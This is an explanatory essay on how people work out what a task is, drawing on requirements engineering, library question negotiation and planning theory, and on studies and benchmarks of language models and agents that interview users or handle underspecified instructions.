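# How people jointly work out what a task is, and whether AI can take part

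## What it means to agree on a task

Agreeing on a task is the work of settling what one person should produce for another. It includes the first request, the questions that follow, the drafts and corrections, and the decisions made along the way. Software engineers study much of it as requirements elicitation, the practice of finding out what the people affected by a system need from it. Reference librarians call it question negotiation. Planners and designers write about problem formulation, which means deciding what the problem is before or while solving it. Researchers in artificial intelligence also study it, because people now give language models many kinds of tasks, often in a single sentence. Language models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive.

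### One request and its gaps

A clinic manager asks an analyst for "a report of missed appointments." The manager has not said whether that includes patients who cancel an hour beforehand, or those who arrive twenty minutes late and find that the doctor has moved on. Nor has the manager said which months the report should cover, who will read it, or what decision it will inform. If the clinic plans to charge patients who repeatedly fail to come, the report needs names, but if it plans to change its opening hours, the report needs counts by weekday and hour, and including names would expose patients for no gain.

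The manager's sentence is a request, which is what a person first says they want and is usually incomplete. A specification describes the task completely enough to act on and to judge the result by. Software projects begin with a request, much as clinic visits do. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) describe the first account of what a system should do as informal, incomplete and often inconsistent, a "rough sketch" that engineers have to turn into a correct specification.

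A request is underspecified if it lacks information the analyst needs to do the task correctly, and ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings. Meyer (1985) draws finer distinctions in a list of seven "sins of the specifier", intended for people who write software requirements. Three of them fit the clinic: silence, where the text does not cover some feature of the problem; ambiguity, where the text allows at least two interpretations of a feature; and contradiction, where two parts of the text define a feature in incompatible ways. The clinic also has a gap that none of these three describes.

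| Kind of gap | At the clinic | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The request names no period | The manager, in a word or two |
| Ambiguous | "Missed" may or may not include late cancellations | The manager, once someone points out both readings |
| Contradictory | The manager adds that the report should name every patient and be fit to hang in the waiting room | The manager, by giving up one of the two |
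| Not yet decided | What the clinic will do about missed appointments | Nobody, until the people concerned decide |

Meyer's definitions apply only to a problem that already has features for the text to describe, well or badly. The clinic has not yet decided what it will do about missed appointments, so the text has no such feature to describe.

A longer description of a task can still leave gaps, as an old programming exercise suggests. Meyer (2018) retells it in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*. The computer scientist Peter Naur described a program that breaks a text into lines of limited length, and may break it only at spaces or existing line ends. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, two experts on testing, noticed that Naur had said nothing about a word longer than the line. Their replacement was four times as long, and Meyer found many faults in it too. Meyer then put the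 problem into mathematics and translated the result back into English, at twice Naur's length. The mathematics made it clear that some texts have no correct output. Naur's description had left open what the program should do with them, so somebody had to decide. Meyer chose to have it stop partway through the overlong word and report an error.

### When a specification is good enough

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), gave an exact account of what a specification has to achieve. It rests on three sorts of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes from their paper. A requirement (R) expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge (K) describes how the world is anyway, without the machine or in spite of it. A specification (S), in this narrower engineering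 sense, is a property that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirements. The specification is adequate if

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts S and K can deduce R from them. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E, for environment, instead of K, and stresses that the deduction may not use any other knowledge of the world. In a later account of the work, Zave credits the framework with defining exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

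K has to be in the formula because customers mostly care about things that a program cannot directly control. In Jackson's elevator example, people want the car to come to their floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read some sensors. Facts about the building link the program's actions to the car's movement, for instance that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor runs upward, and that it coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops.

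The clinic's program is in the same position. It reads rows in a booking database, and the manager cares about people who did or did not come. Suppose the manager has settled that a late cancellation counts, so that a patient "missed" an appointment by staying away with less than 24 hours' notice or none. Then, for every appointment:

- R: the appointment is on the list if and only if the patient missed it.
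- K: the database marks the appointment "no-show" if and only if the patient missed it.
- S: the program lists the appointment if and only if the database marks it "no-show."

K permits replacing every mention of the "no-show" mark in S with "the patient missed it," and the result is R. This reasoning is valid, but whether K is true depends on what the receptionists do. Suppose they mark everyone who rings as "cancelled," even ten minutes before the appointment, because that frees the slot. In a month when 40 patients miss appointments, 15 of them after a late call, the program lists 25 and still passes every test against S. A manager who wanted to know whether late callers are a problem would conclude from the list that there were no late callers.

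Engineers have met this failure in more serious forms. Van Lamsweerde's essay in *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, much as the word "no-show" tracks a receptionist's keystroke. The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993 is a less certain case. Ladkin reports that the aircraft landed in a thunderstorm and overran the runway, and that two people died. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have" come from a false assumption in the braking logic that the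 wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On standing water, the wheels may not turn even while the plane is moving.

Jackson's remedy starts with giving every basic term a rule for recognizing the thing it stands for, without assuming that an everyday noun already has one. He asks about airline software, "Is a flight that is cancelled a flight?", and one could ask the same about a missed appointment. No rule settles every hard case, but it has to be good enough for its purpose. Jackson notes that "b is a bird" will do for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution.

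Some requirements cannot be met by any program. If the manager wants to separate patients who forgot from patients who had no way to travel, and the clinic has never recorded reasons, then no S would yield R. The clinic would first have to change what its staff ask and write down.

The formula can test S against R only once R has been chosen, and it doesn't help with choosing R. Easterbrook (2004) argues in *What are requirements?* that describing a problem separately from its solutions is worthwhile, but that for most systems nobody can keep the two fully apart. For example, a user who sees an early prototype will think of new things she wants from it. So it matters how people come to want things.

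### How a need becomes a request

Librarians described this well before software engineers had their formula. Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* drew on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists, and set out four levels of an information need. The visceral need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is a description in the person's mind, probably ambiguous and rambling. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, changed to fit what they expect the files to hold.

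The clinic manager may have gone through all four. At first the manager felt uneasy that doctors sat idle on some afternoons while the waiting list grew, and then began to suspect that people were not turning up or that the clinic was booking them badly. Next, the manager formed a question about how many booked slots go unused, and why. The manager then asked the analyst for "a report of missed appointments," because the manager knows that the booking system can print reports and has a column for no-shows. This request is narrower than the question and leaves out the reasons slots go unused.

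Taylor advises librarians to work back from the compromised need to the formalized one and, if possible, to the conscious one. In the interviews, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation, and someone who asked for a directory address turned out to need a search on molds. Taylor found that inquirers often cannot define what they want but can say why they want it. The evidence is testimony from experienced practitioners, and Taylor said that no quantitative data on the process existed. Taylor offered the levels only as convenient points along a continuum.

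Taylor thought the visceral need itself changes as information comes in, so "working back" does not mean recovering a fixed need. He saw an inquiry as an area of doubt, open to negotiation, rather than as a command. When about twenty students at Lehigh University kept records of their own searches, he observed that searchers have to change the question if their sources do not give an acceptable answer.

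Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, went further in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, which can be written down in full and given to someone to solve, with the "wicked" problems of public policy, which have no definitive formulation. What people need to know to state a wicked problem depends on what they might do about it. For example, if the cause of poverty is a weak regional economy, the problem is one of economic policy, but if the cause is a lack of skills, the schools become part of the problem. Each explanation already points to a remedy, so planners can't formulate the problem separately from working out how to solve it. They also can't prove that the work is done. They stop because they run out of time or money, or decide that the result is good enough.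 Zave and Jackson's formula does provide a test for when the work is done, but only for people who already have their requirements.

Even in a monthly report, the problem depends on the remedy to a small extent. If patients forget their appointments, the clinic will want to send reminders, and the report should show who has a working phone number. If they cannot get to the clinic, it should show where they live. If the clinic books people three months ahead, it should show the delay between booking and appointment, which makes the report more about the clinic's conduct than its patients'. The report is hardly a full wicked problem, since the analyst can run it again. Rittel and Webber had in mind freeways and school curricula, where every attempt has lasting effects.

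### Recovering a specification and building one

Recovering a specification means getting details from someone who already knows them, while building one means settling details that neither party had decided before the exchange. The manager knows which months the report should cover, so the analyst only has to ask. But the manager may not be able to say what the clinic will do with the report. The analyst might make more progress by showing that the count is 25 without late callers and 40 with them, and letting the manager work out whether the difference matters.

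*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between these two, which it calls discovery. A user asks a model for a personal essay, finds the draft not quite right and cannot say why. The model asks what tone the user would like, and the user does not know. The user recognizes what they wanted only after seeing one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the person could have said beforehand. If they could have answered correctly, they already had the detail in mind. If they would have known the right answer only on seeing it, they are discovering it. If their answer would have depended on the options offered, the two parties are building it. Most real tasks mix all three.

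The distinction matters for judging AI because recovery is much easier to test. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. To score a model on unclear requests, they need to know the right outcome, and the obvious way to know it is to start with a complete request and remove or obscure parts of it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) lists the goals and details in a request, then replaces the words that identify the goal with vaguer ones, so that "translate" becomes "process" and "summarize" becomes "work on." *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) redacts parts of full specifications, though it also includes real users who write their own requests and decide when to stop.

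The person in such a test is often a simulated user, a language model that usually has the full specification. The model under test may be an agent, a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a database. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent questions a simulated user before starting a software task. A model that the researchers trained to ask questions matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Such figures are useful, and researchers can produce them because the answers are fixed before the agent starts asking.

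Newer benchmarks let the user's wishes change during the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that both leading and open-source models do substantially worse when this happens. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) surveys these benchmarks and observes that most introduce the changes on a schedule or in response to set outcomes. The model therefore still has to discover what the test's designer wrote in advance.

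Kim and colleagues come closer to modelling how users construct their wishes in conversation. Their simulated user begins with a few broad wishes and can voice a narrower one only after the assistant has asked about it directly or shown an example. A clarifying question, meant to settle what the task is, can therefore easily fail to draw out a wish. When the researchers instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to help users find out what they wanted, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, responded to the same instruction by offering concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The assistant could uncover only wishes already contained in a tree, which another model had derived from a finished story, article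 or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery and not construction, and that users who construct their wishes in conversation give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

It is hard to say how often people who use language models are building in this sense. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews earlier research in which users struggle to articulate their goals and goals emerge through the interaction, but this doesn't establish how often either happens. When people do build, there is no correct answer to check the result against. One would have to ask whether the manager understands the choice about late callers and still stands by it a month later, and whether the analyst, or the model in the analyst's place, steered that choice through the options it happened to show.

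Agreeing on a task follows a rough order, usually starting with an interview. Whoever will do the task then decides which missing details to ask about, which to look up and which to assume. A language model has to notice that details are missing before it can do any of these. The questions must be ones the other person can answer. Both sides check that they have understood the same thing, which adds to their common ground, the knowledge they know they share. They revise the task in response to drafts and new facts, since problem and solution tend to develop together. If several people have a stake in the result, they also have to agree with one another. Anything nobody raised becomes an assumption in the result, which the others can correct only if someone states it.

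## Interviewing someone about what they need

Analysts use interviews more than any other technique to find out what need is behind a request. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, note that engineers speak of eliciting requirements instead of collecting them, because some requirements emerge and develop during the work. So an interviewer usually has to draw out some details the person already knows and help them work out others.

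### How an interview runs

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) repeats a standard account that divides interviewing into four stages: the analyst prepares, holds the interview, writes up the results, and combines them with what other people said. A structured interview follows a fixed list of questions, an unstructured one has no list, and a semi-structured one has a list that the analyst may leave to follow up an answer. Structured interviews give more consistent results, while unstructured ones take longer but can reach topics that nobody thought to list.

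To prepare for the clinic report, the analyst prints last month's no-show list and arranges to see a receptionist as well as the manager, since the manager doesn't enter the data.

The analyst asks the manager about the work before the report: "What happens here when somebody doesn't turn up?" The manager explains that the doctor catches up on letters, unless reception can find someone on the waiting list. The analyst asks when that works. "If they ring by nine, we can usually fill a ten o'clock," the manager says. So some late cancellations leave no gap, an exception that nothing in the request suggested.

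The analyst then asks for a reason: "What would you do if the number turned out to be high?" The manager isn't sure, but mentions that the doctors complain about empty afternoons. So the analyst asks about a real one: "Take last Tuesday. What happened, slot by slot?" The manager opens the diary and counts four empty slots. Two patients did not come, one cancelled at lunchtime, and nobody had booked the fourth. A report of missed appointments would leave out the fourth slot, even though the doctor was idle then too.

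Finally, the analyst summarizes what the manager seems to want, which is a count of the slots in which a doctor had no patient, split by cause and excluding any slot that reception refilled. The summary gives the manager something definite to correct. The manager agrees with it, but adds that the refilled slots should appear somewhere after all, because finding replacements takes the receptionist an hour a day.

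The analyst brought out a detail the manager already knew, the nine o'clock calls, but the decision to count empty slots instead of absent patients was new to both of them. Korn and colleagues drew similar advice from published guidelines: ask about the system already in use, let the customer walk through a scenario step by step, summarize the main points, and ask who else has a stake.

### What people leave unsaid

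The manager did not mention refilled slots at first because everybody at the clinic knows about them. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) use "tacit knowledge" to mean anything a customer knows but, for whatever reason, never tells the analyst. This includes what seems too obvious to say, what is hard to put into words, and presumably what the customer would rather keep quiet. Asking for it directly rarely helps, because the customer doesn't know which facts the analyst is missing.

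Ferrari and colleagues studied 34 interviews between customers and analysts and sorted the ambiguities that came up. They concluded that ambiguity, though often seen as a major obstacle to passing on knowledge, can often help an analyst discover what is tacit. Suppose the manager says that a patient "was moved." The analyst can't tell whether that means to another doctor or to another day, and asks. The analyst learns that when absent patients rebook, the receptionist drags the old appointment to the new date, so the database keeps no record that they missed the first one. Ferrari and colleagues support their conclusion with examples from the interviews and their own experience.

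An ambiguity is useful only if the analyst notices it. The manager and the analyst may both say "missed" for an hour, mean different things by it, and leave satisfied. *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2016) singles out this unnoticed misunderstanding as particularly dangerous. Preliminary results in *Interview Review* (2017) suggest that it is also common, since in 46% of cases reviewers found ambiguities that the analysts had not noticed. A second listener therefore seems worth having, although the figure doesn't show how many of those ambiguities would have damaged the result.

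Beginners also make simpler mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues had one researcher take notes while novices interviewed a customer, and two others review the recordings. They identified 34 different mistakes and grouped them into seven themes. In a further study, Bano and colleagues (2019) found that students struggled most with wording questions, leaving questions out, and ordering the interview, and did not improve over three interviews. Omitted questions may be the hardest of these mistakes to learn from, because they don't appear in the notes.

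### Which questions bring out more

Instead of interviewing people, analysts can ask them to sort cards into groups, rank items, or think aloud while they work. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the experiments that compared elicitation techniques. It started with 564 candidate publications and kept 26, which reported 30 studies of 43 techniques. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do less well. Analyst experience did not appear to matter, and the studies did not find significant benefits from intermediate representations, such as diagrams drawn during the elicitation.

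Davis and colleagues called these findings preliminary because most of the studies had not been replicated. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies and again favored interviews in most situations. They noted that interviews can be less efficient than card sorting or laddering, in which the analyst arranges what a user says into a hierarchy. Few of the experiments reported enough statistics to pool their results, so the reviewers grouped similar techniques and counted how many studies favored each group. This method can suggest that interviews work better, but not how much better.

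*Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination* (Rogich and Browne, 1998) tested what to ask in a structured interview. Forty-five adults who used computers at work described what they would need from an online grocery shop, in three groups of 15 that each heard different prompts. The control group heard only question words such as "who" and "what." The second group heard prompts based on a theory of how people organize knowledge. The third heard prompts about goals, processes, tasks and data, and others designed to counter overconfidence and the habit of naming whatever comes to mind most easily. The table gives the averages per person.

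| Prompts | Requirements | General topics | Detailed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | 30.8 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge structure | 40.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Task characteristics | 66.3 | 9.1 | 19.3 |

The task prompts produced more than twice as many requirements as the question words and six times as many detailed topics. The difference in general topics was not statistically significant, so the better prompts made people say much more about roughly the same subjects. In *Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation*, Jan (2016) gave 97 students written questionnaires and again got more requirements from task prompts than from question words. Unlike Rogich and Browne, Jan also reports a wider spread of topics.

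Rogich and Browne chose online groceries because such shops were rare at the time, so participants were unlikely to have thought about the requirements beforehand. This makes the experiment an unusual example of people building a specification, at least in part. The choice also left the researchers without a list of right answers, so they could only count what people came up with. They didn't test whether anyone would still want all 66 things after seeing the shop.

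### Knowing when to stop

An analyst can always ask another question, so they need a way to decide when they have enough answers. *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* (Pitts and Browne, 1998) describes four rules that people may use, usually without stating them.

| Rule | The analyst stops when | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude threshold | They feel sure enough that they have what they need | "I could write this report now" |
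| Difference threshold | The latest answer adds too little | The last answer brought nothing new |
| Mental list | Every item on a list in their head has an answer | They know the period, the readers and the layout |
| Representational stability | Their picture of the problem stops changing | New answers fit what they already believe about the empty afternoons |

Any of these rules can end an interview too early. If an analyst's mental list lacks "slots refilled by reception", the analyst will complete it without learning about a key part of the problem. An analyst who waits until the manager offers nothing new may stop when the manager is tired but still has more to explain.

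To see which rules analysts use, Pitts and Browne ran an experiment with working systems analysts who had at least two years' experience. Each analyst interviewed the same person about an online grocery application, and that person answered from prepared cards. The analysts thought aloud and filled in a questionnaire afterwards, from which the researchers inferred the rule each had used. Rogich and Browne's study used the same product but a different task. In Pitts and Browne's experiment, the answers existed before the interview and the analysts had to recover them.

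*Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) reports laboratory results for 54 practicing analysts. Those who used certain stopping rules elicited more requirements, and more complete ones. Experience influenced which rules an analyst applied, which is in slight tension with Davis and colleagues' finding that experience did not appear to matter. The evidence on stopping is thin. *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations* (Carrizo, Dieste and López) lists among the experiment's limitations that it had only one interviewee and measured the stopping rules in only one way. The researchers also did not assign the rules, so better analysts may have preferred the more effective rules.

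In their earlier paper, Pitts and Browne also proposed a remedy: giving analysts more prompts once they believe they have finished. The prompts call for a scenario, a specific instance or an argument against what the analyst has so far. At the clinic, the analyst might ask, "Suppose a doctor says these figures are unfair. What would they point to?" The manager might answer that one doctor deliberately keeps slots empty for emergencies. Such prompts take time, and choosing the most useful question is a separate problem.

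### Language models as interviewers

Korn and colleagues built LLMREI, a chatbot that conducts requirements interviews by text. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In early trials the model kept behaving like an assistant and waited for the user to lead. The researchers then wrote two sets of instructions. The short one, three sentences long, made the model the interviewer and limited it to one question at a time, or two on the same topic. The long one added a five-step interview guide. They also tried training an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 50 transcripts of interviews conducted by students, but gave this up because the model asked unclear questions, lost track of the interview's purpose and once switched to another language.

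The chatbot conducted 33 interviews with students, most of them in computer science. Each student played the owner of either a hair and nail salon or a ski resort with three sites, based on a written description. Participants then rated interviews for the kinds of mistakes that Bano and colleagues cataloged, leaving out those that cannot apply to a chatbot, such as an unclear voice. For comparison, the researchers used ratings of 18 interviews conducted by students whose training was based on typical mistakes. The chatbot and the students made similar numbers of mistakes. Reviewers disagreed that a given mistake had occurred in 64.23% of ratings with the long instructions and 59.1% with the short ones. Raters scored the chatbot slightly higher than the students on communication, and it was more methodical about ranking features and summarizing at the end. These results show that the chatbot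 performed about as well as trained students, but they don't show that it matches professional analysts.

To measure coverage, Korn and colleagues listed 12 requirements for the ski resort and 8 for the salon, then looked for them in the interview summaries. With the short instructions, the chatbot fully elicited 60.94% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.76%. It did somewhat worse with the long instructions, though not significantly. In six salon interviews, it never brought out two of the eight requirements. The researchers had no coverage figure for human interviewers, so it is hard to say whether 61% is good.

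The chatbot was good at following up. With the short instructions, 44.4% of its questions went deeper into something specific to the conversation, and another 15.3% introduced an idea that had not come up. With the long instructions, the shares were 32.3% and 10.4%. When a participant at the ski resort explained which staff needed access to which of the three sites, the chatbot asked how often the sites should synchronize their data, a question that a fixed list would be unlikely to include.

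The new ideas are harder to judge. The chatbot suggested appointment reminders and loyalty programs to salon owners, and Korn and colleagues observed that its suggestions sometimes influenced the direction of the conversation. When one participant was unsure how to walk through a booking and wanted help, the chatbot wrote the walk-through itself. An analyst asks for a scenario to learn how the other person imagines the work, but this participant could only react to the chatbot's version. The score didn't measure whether these contributions helped, because it counted only requirements that the researchers had taken from the written description.

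The chatbot also gave one participant an unfounded price estimate. When others showed impatience, it ended the interview quickly, sometimes without summarizing or asking who else to consult. A considerate human interviewer might do the same, but would probably arrange another conversation.

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with a simulated user to compare seven models on 101 website projects. Three doctoral students rewrote each project's description as a full specification, then reduced it to a short request that kept the main functions. A request might include a search function without specifying what people can search by. The omitted details became 632 hidden requirements, about six per website. Jin and colleagues sorted them into interaction (how people operate the site), content (what it shows) and style (how it looks).

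The model under test has up to 20 turns, and in each it asks one question or ends the interview. A version of GPT-5 plays the user. It answers in one to three sentences and reveals a hidden requirement only if the question bears on it. A second copy judges which requirement, if any, each question elicited. Coverage is the share of the scenario's hidden requirements that the model elicited. The table gives average results when the models asked their questions without first writing out their reasoning.

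| Model | Turns | Coverage | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

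Several of these models already have successors, so the ranking is dated. GPT-5.2 used almost every turn available and still missed most of the hidden requirements, while GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 stopped after about four turns, too few to uncover six separate requirements one at a time. Most of the websites had hidden style requirements, but the models almost never elicited one, even though "How should it look?" would have been an obvious question.

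Letting the models reason in writing before each question affected the timing of their useful questions more than how much they found out. Jin and colleagues measured timing with a score in which a useful question at turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is one point at the first turn and half a point at the third. They divided the total by the best possible score for an interview of that length. All seven models improved on this measure, but coverage rose for three and fell for four. DeepSeek's interviews shrank from 11.4 turns to 5.7, and its coverage fell from 32% to 19%. The timing score may not reflect such a loss, since a model that asks one useful question and then stops gets the maximum score.

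The 32% is not directly comparable with LLMREI's 61%. Korn and colleagues counted all the requirements in the description, including the obvious ones, and their students could volunteer information the chatbot hadn't asked for. The simulated user could not, whereas a real client who cares about how a website looks may well bring it up. Jin and colleagues checked the simulated user against 33 interviews with people. It agreed well with them about when to reveal a requirement, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But those interviews were 15 salon and 18 ski resort sessions, the same numbers as in LLMREI, so the "real users" appear to have been the same students playing roles.

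Even with these reservations, the two studies suggest that models are better at responding to what someone has just said than at keeping track of what nobody has mentioned. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes the same weakness in free-form interviews by models, and also finds that they tend to ask generic questions early on. Its remedy is to combine the model's questions with an organized record of interviewing experience. Jin and colleagues likewise suggest giving models an explicit map of topics to work through, which would be a written version of the analyst's mental list. Such a map should help with predictable topics such as style, but would help less with the clinic's refilled slots, which are unlikely to be on anybody's list.

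Another approach leaves the interview to people and has a model read the transcript. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) tests this on interviews from industry. The system extracted stated requirements with an average F1 score of 84.4%, which combines the share of requirements it found with the share of its findings that were correct. It also inferred unstated requirements from remarks about how people worked and what gave them trouble, and linked each to a passage in the transcript. On average, experts in the field thought that 75% of these inferred requirements could usefully automate work or save time. Because the experts judged only usefulness, an analyst would still have to ask the people interviewed whether they wanted them.

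## Choosing between asking, looking it up and assuming

Even a thorough interview leaves gaps. Suppose the analyst starts on the clinic report and reads in the notes that the manager wanted to begin with "the afternoon session," but the clinic runs three afternoon sessions: general appointments, diabetes checks and vaccinations.

The analyst has four sensible options. They can ask the manager which session the report should cover. They can search the material they already have, such as the staff rota or the manager's emails. They can assume the manager meant general appointments, and say so. Or they can draft the figures for a single afternoon and see whether the manager recognizes what they wanted. The analyst could also guess silently, but then the manager might never learn there was anything to correct.

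### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the loss someone expects if they act on what they know now, minus the loss they expect if they get the answer first. Asking is worthwhile when this value is greater than the loss caused by asking itself.

Suppose the analyst thinks the manager meant general appointments with probability 0.6, diabetes checks with probability 0.3 and vaccinations with probability 0.1. The analyst has to check every slot against the diary by hand, so redoing the report for another session would take 240 minutes. If they guess general appointments, they will be wrong with probability 0.4 and lose 0.4 × 240 = 96 minutes on average. A correct answer would prevent that loss. If asking takes 10 minutes of the two people's time, it saves a net 86 minutes on average.

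The manager may not know which session they meant, perhaps because they had not thought about it. If they can answer only half the time, asking saves an average of 48 minutes and takes 10, a net saving of 38. Asking would lose time on average only if the chance of a usable answer fell below 10/96, or about one in ten.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and *c* the cost of a question that the other person can certainly answer. Asking beats guessing if

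*p* × *L* > *c*

For the full report, *c*/*L* is 10/240, so the analyst should ask unless they are at least 96% sure. For a draft that takes 5 minutes to redo, *c* is greater than *L*, so asking isn't worthwhile however unsure the analyst is.

The table compares the options under two more assumptions. The rota takes 4 minutes to find and resolves the question half the time. If the analyst announces an assumption by email and carries on working, the manager replies after an hour.

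| Option | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guess and tell nobody | 0.4 × 240 = 96 |
| Assume, say so and start work | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Ask | 10 |
| Check the rota, then ask if necessary | 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 |
| Show a draft that takes 5 minutes to redo | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

Showing a draft takes the least time here, as long as the manager needs less than about 7 minutes to look at it. If the manager were in the next room and could answer in one minute, asking would take the least time.

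The method also needs a complete list of readings. An analyst who has never heard of the vaccination session can't give it a probability, and so will be overconfident. The figure of 240 minutes applies only if someone notices the mistake. If the manager mistakes the diabetes figures for those for general appointments and cancels a session because of them, the loss is much larger than an afternoon's work.

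Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, apply the same rule to agents. An ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. They list three drawbacks: the question interrupts the person, the work may have to wait for a reply, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. They measure the benefit of questions and some effects of the drawbacks, but leave combining the two in one calculation to future work.

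### When people let an ambiguity pass

People don't seem to ask about every ambiguity they meet. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studies 100 conversations from a building task in the video game Minecraft. An "architect" who can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks tells a "builder" where to place them. Experts had already marked the questions in these conversations, as well as ambiguous references such as "that" or "the red end." The paper combines the two sets of notes to see whether the ambiguous references led to questions.

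The players almost never asked for clarification when a reference was ambiguous. They asked 182 clarification questions and 218 questions to confirm something, but Madge and colleagues found only one case in which a later clarification question came close to being about an ambiguous reference. Many of the ambiguities did not affect the task. When an architect says "that's perfect," it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower, so an answer would not help.

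The builders asked about missing details that would affect the structure. When an architect requested two more blocks without naming a color, the builder asked "what color blocks?" There were six colors, so a guess would probably have been wrong. Builders also placed blocks first and then asked "like that?", much like showing a draft. That makes sense in a game where removing a block takes only a moment.

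Sometimes guessing led to extra work. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one," and the builder chose the wrong block and had to correct the work. Another wanted "the same thing on the other side," and the builder later made extensive revisions. Language models given the same conversations up to those points asked which block and which direction the architects meant.

The researchers also counted relevant questions about 16 ambiguous references to things in the scene. The human builders had asked none. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B asked five, and the other models and prompts produced zero to three. However, the researchers had instructed the models to include a question whenever something was potentially unclear, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The models never acted first and checked afterwards, as the builders tended to do. Madge and colleagues did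 not measure whether the extra questions would have improved the buildings.

They also tested whether reasoning makes models ask more. Llama 2 13B, an older model, asked 276 questions with ordinary instructions, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also given a worked example. But the example ended with a question about which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so the model may have copied it.

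### Agents with missing instructions

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and testing company, studied this choice in longer tasks, where an agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps. They started with tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair real programs. The researchers kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so that a failure with shortened instructions would probably come from the missing information. They then removed four kinds of information from the instructions.

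| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example of the resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary," without a reader or length |
| Constraint | Limits, rules or methods | "List top customers," without a measure of "top" |
| Input | Which data or tools to use | "Use the latest dataset," without a location |
| Context | Background needed to understand the request | "Send the report to the team," without saying which team |

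To choose what to remove, a language model scored each piece of information for criticality (how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value) and guessability (whether the agent could work out the right one). The priority score was criticality multiplied by one minus guessability. This is roughly the clinic calculation, with criticality in place of the 240 minutes and one minus guessability in place of the 0.4.

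The researchers then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the gaps mattered. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if they sometimes succeeded but ended up with different results, and benign if they reliably filled it in correctly. In one benign case, the detail that the job was for a new graduate in software engineering was left out of a request for a job description, and the agents still succeeded. The researchers dropped variants that had become a different but complete task, such as "Find all users" when the original specified an age range. The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

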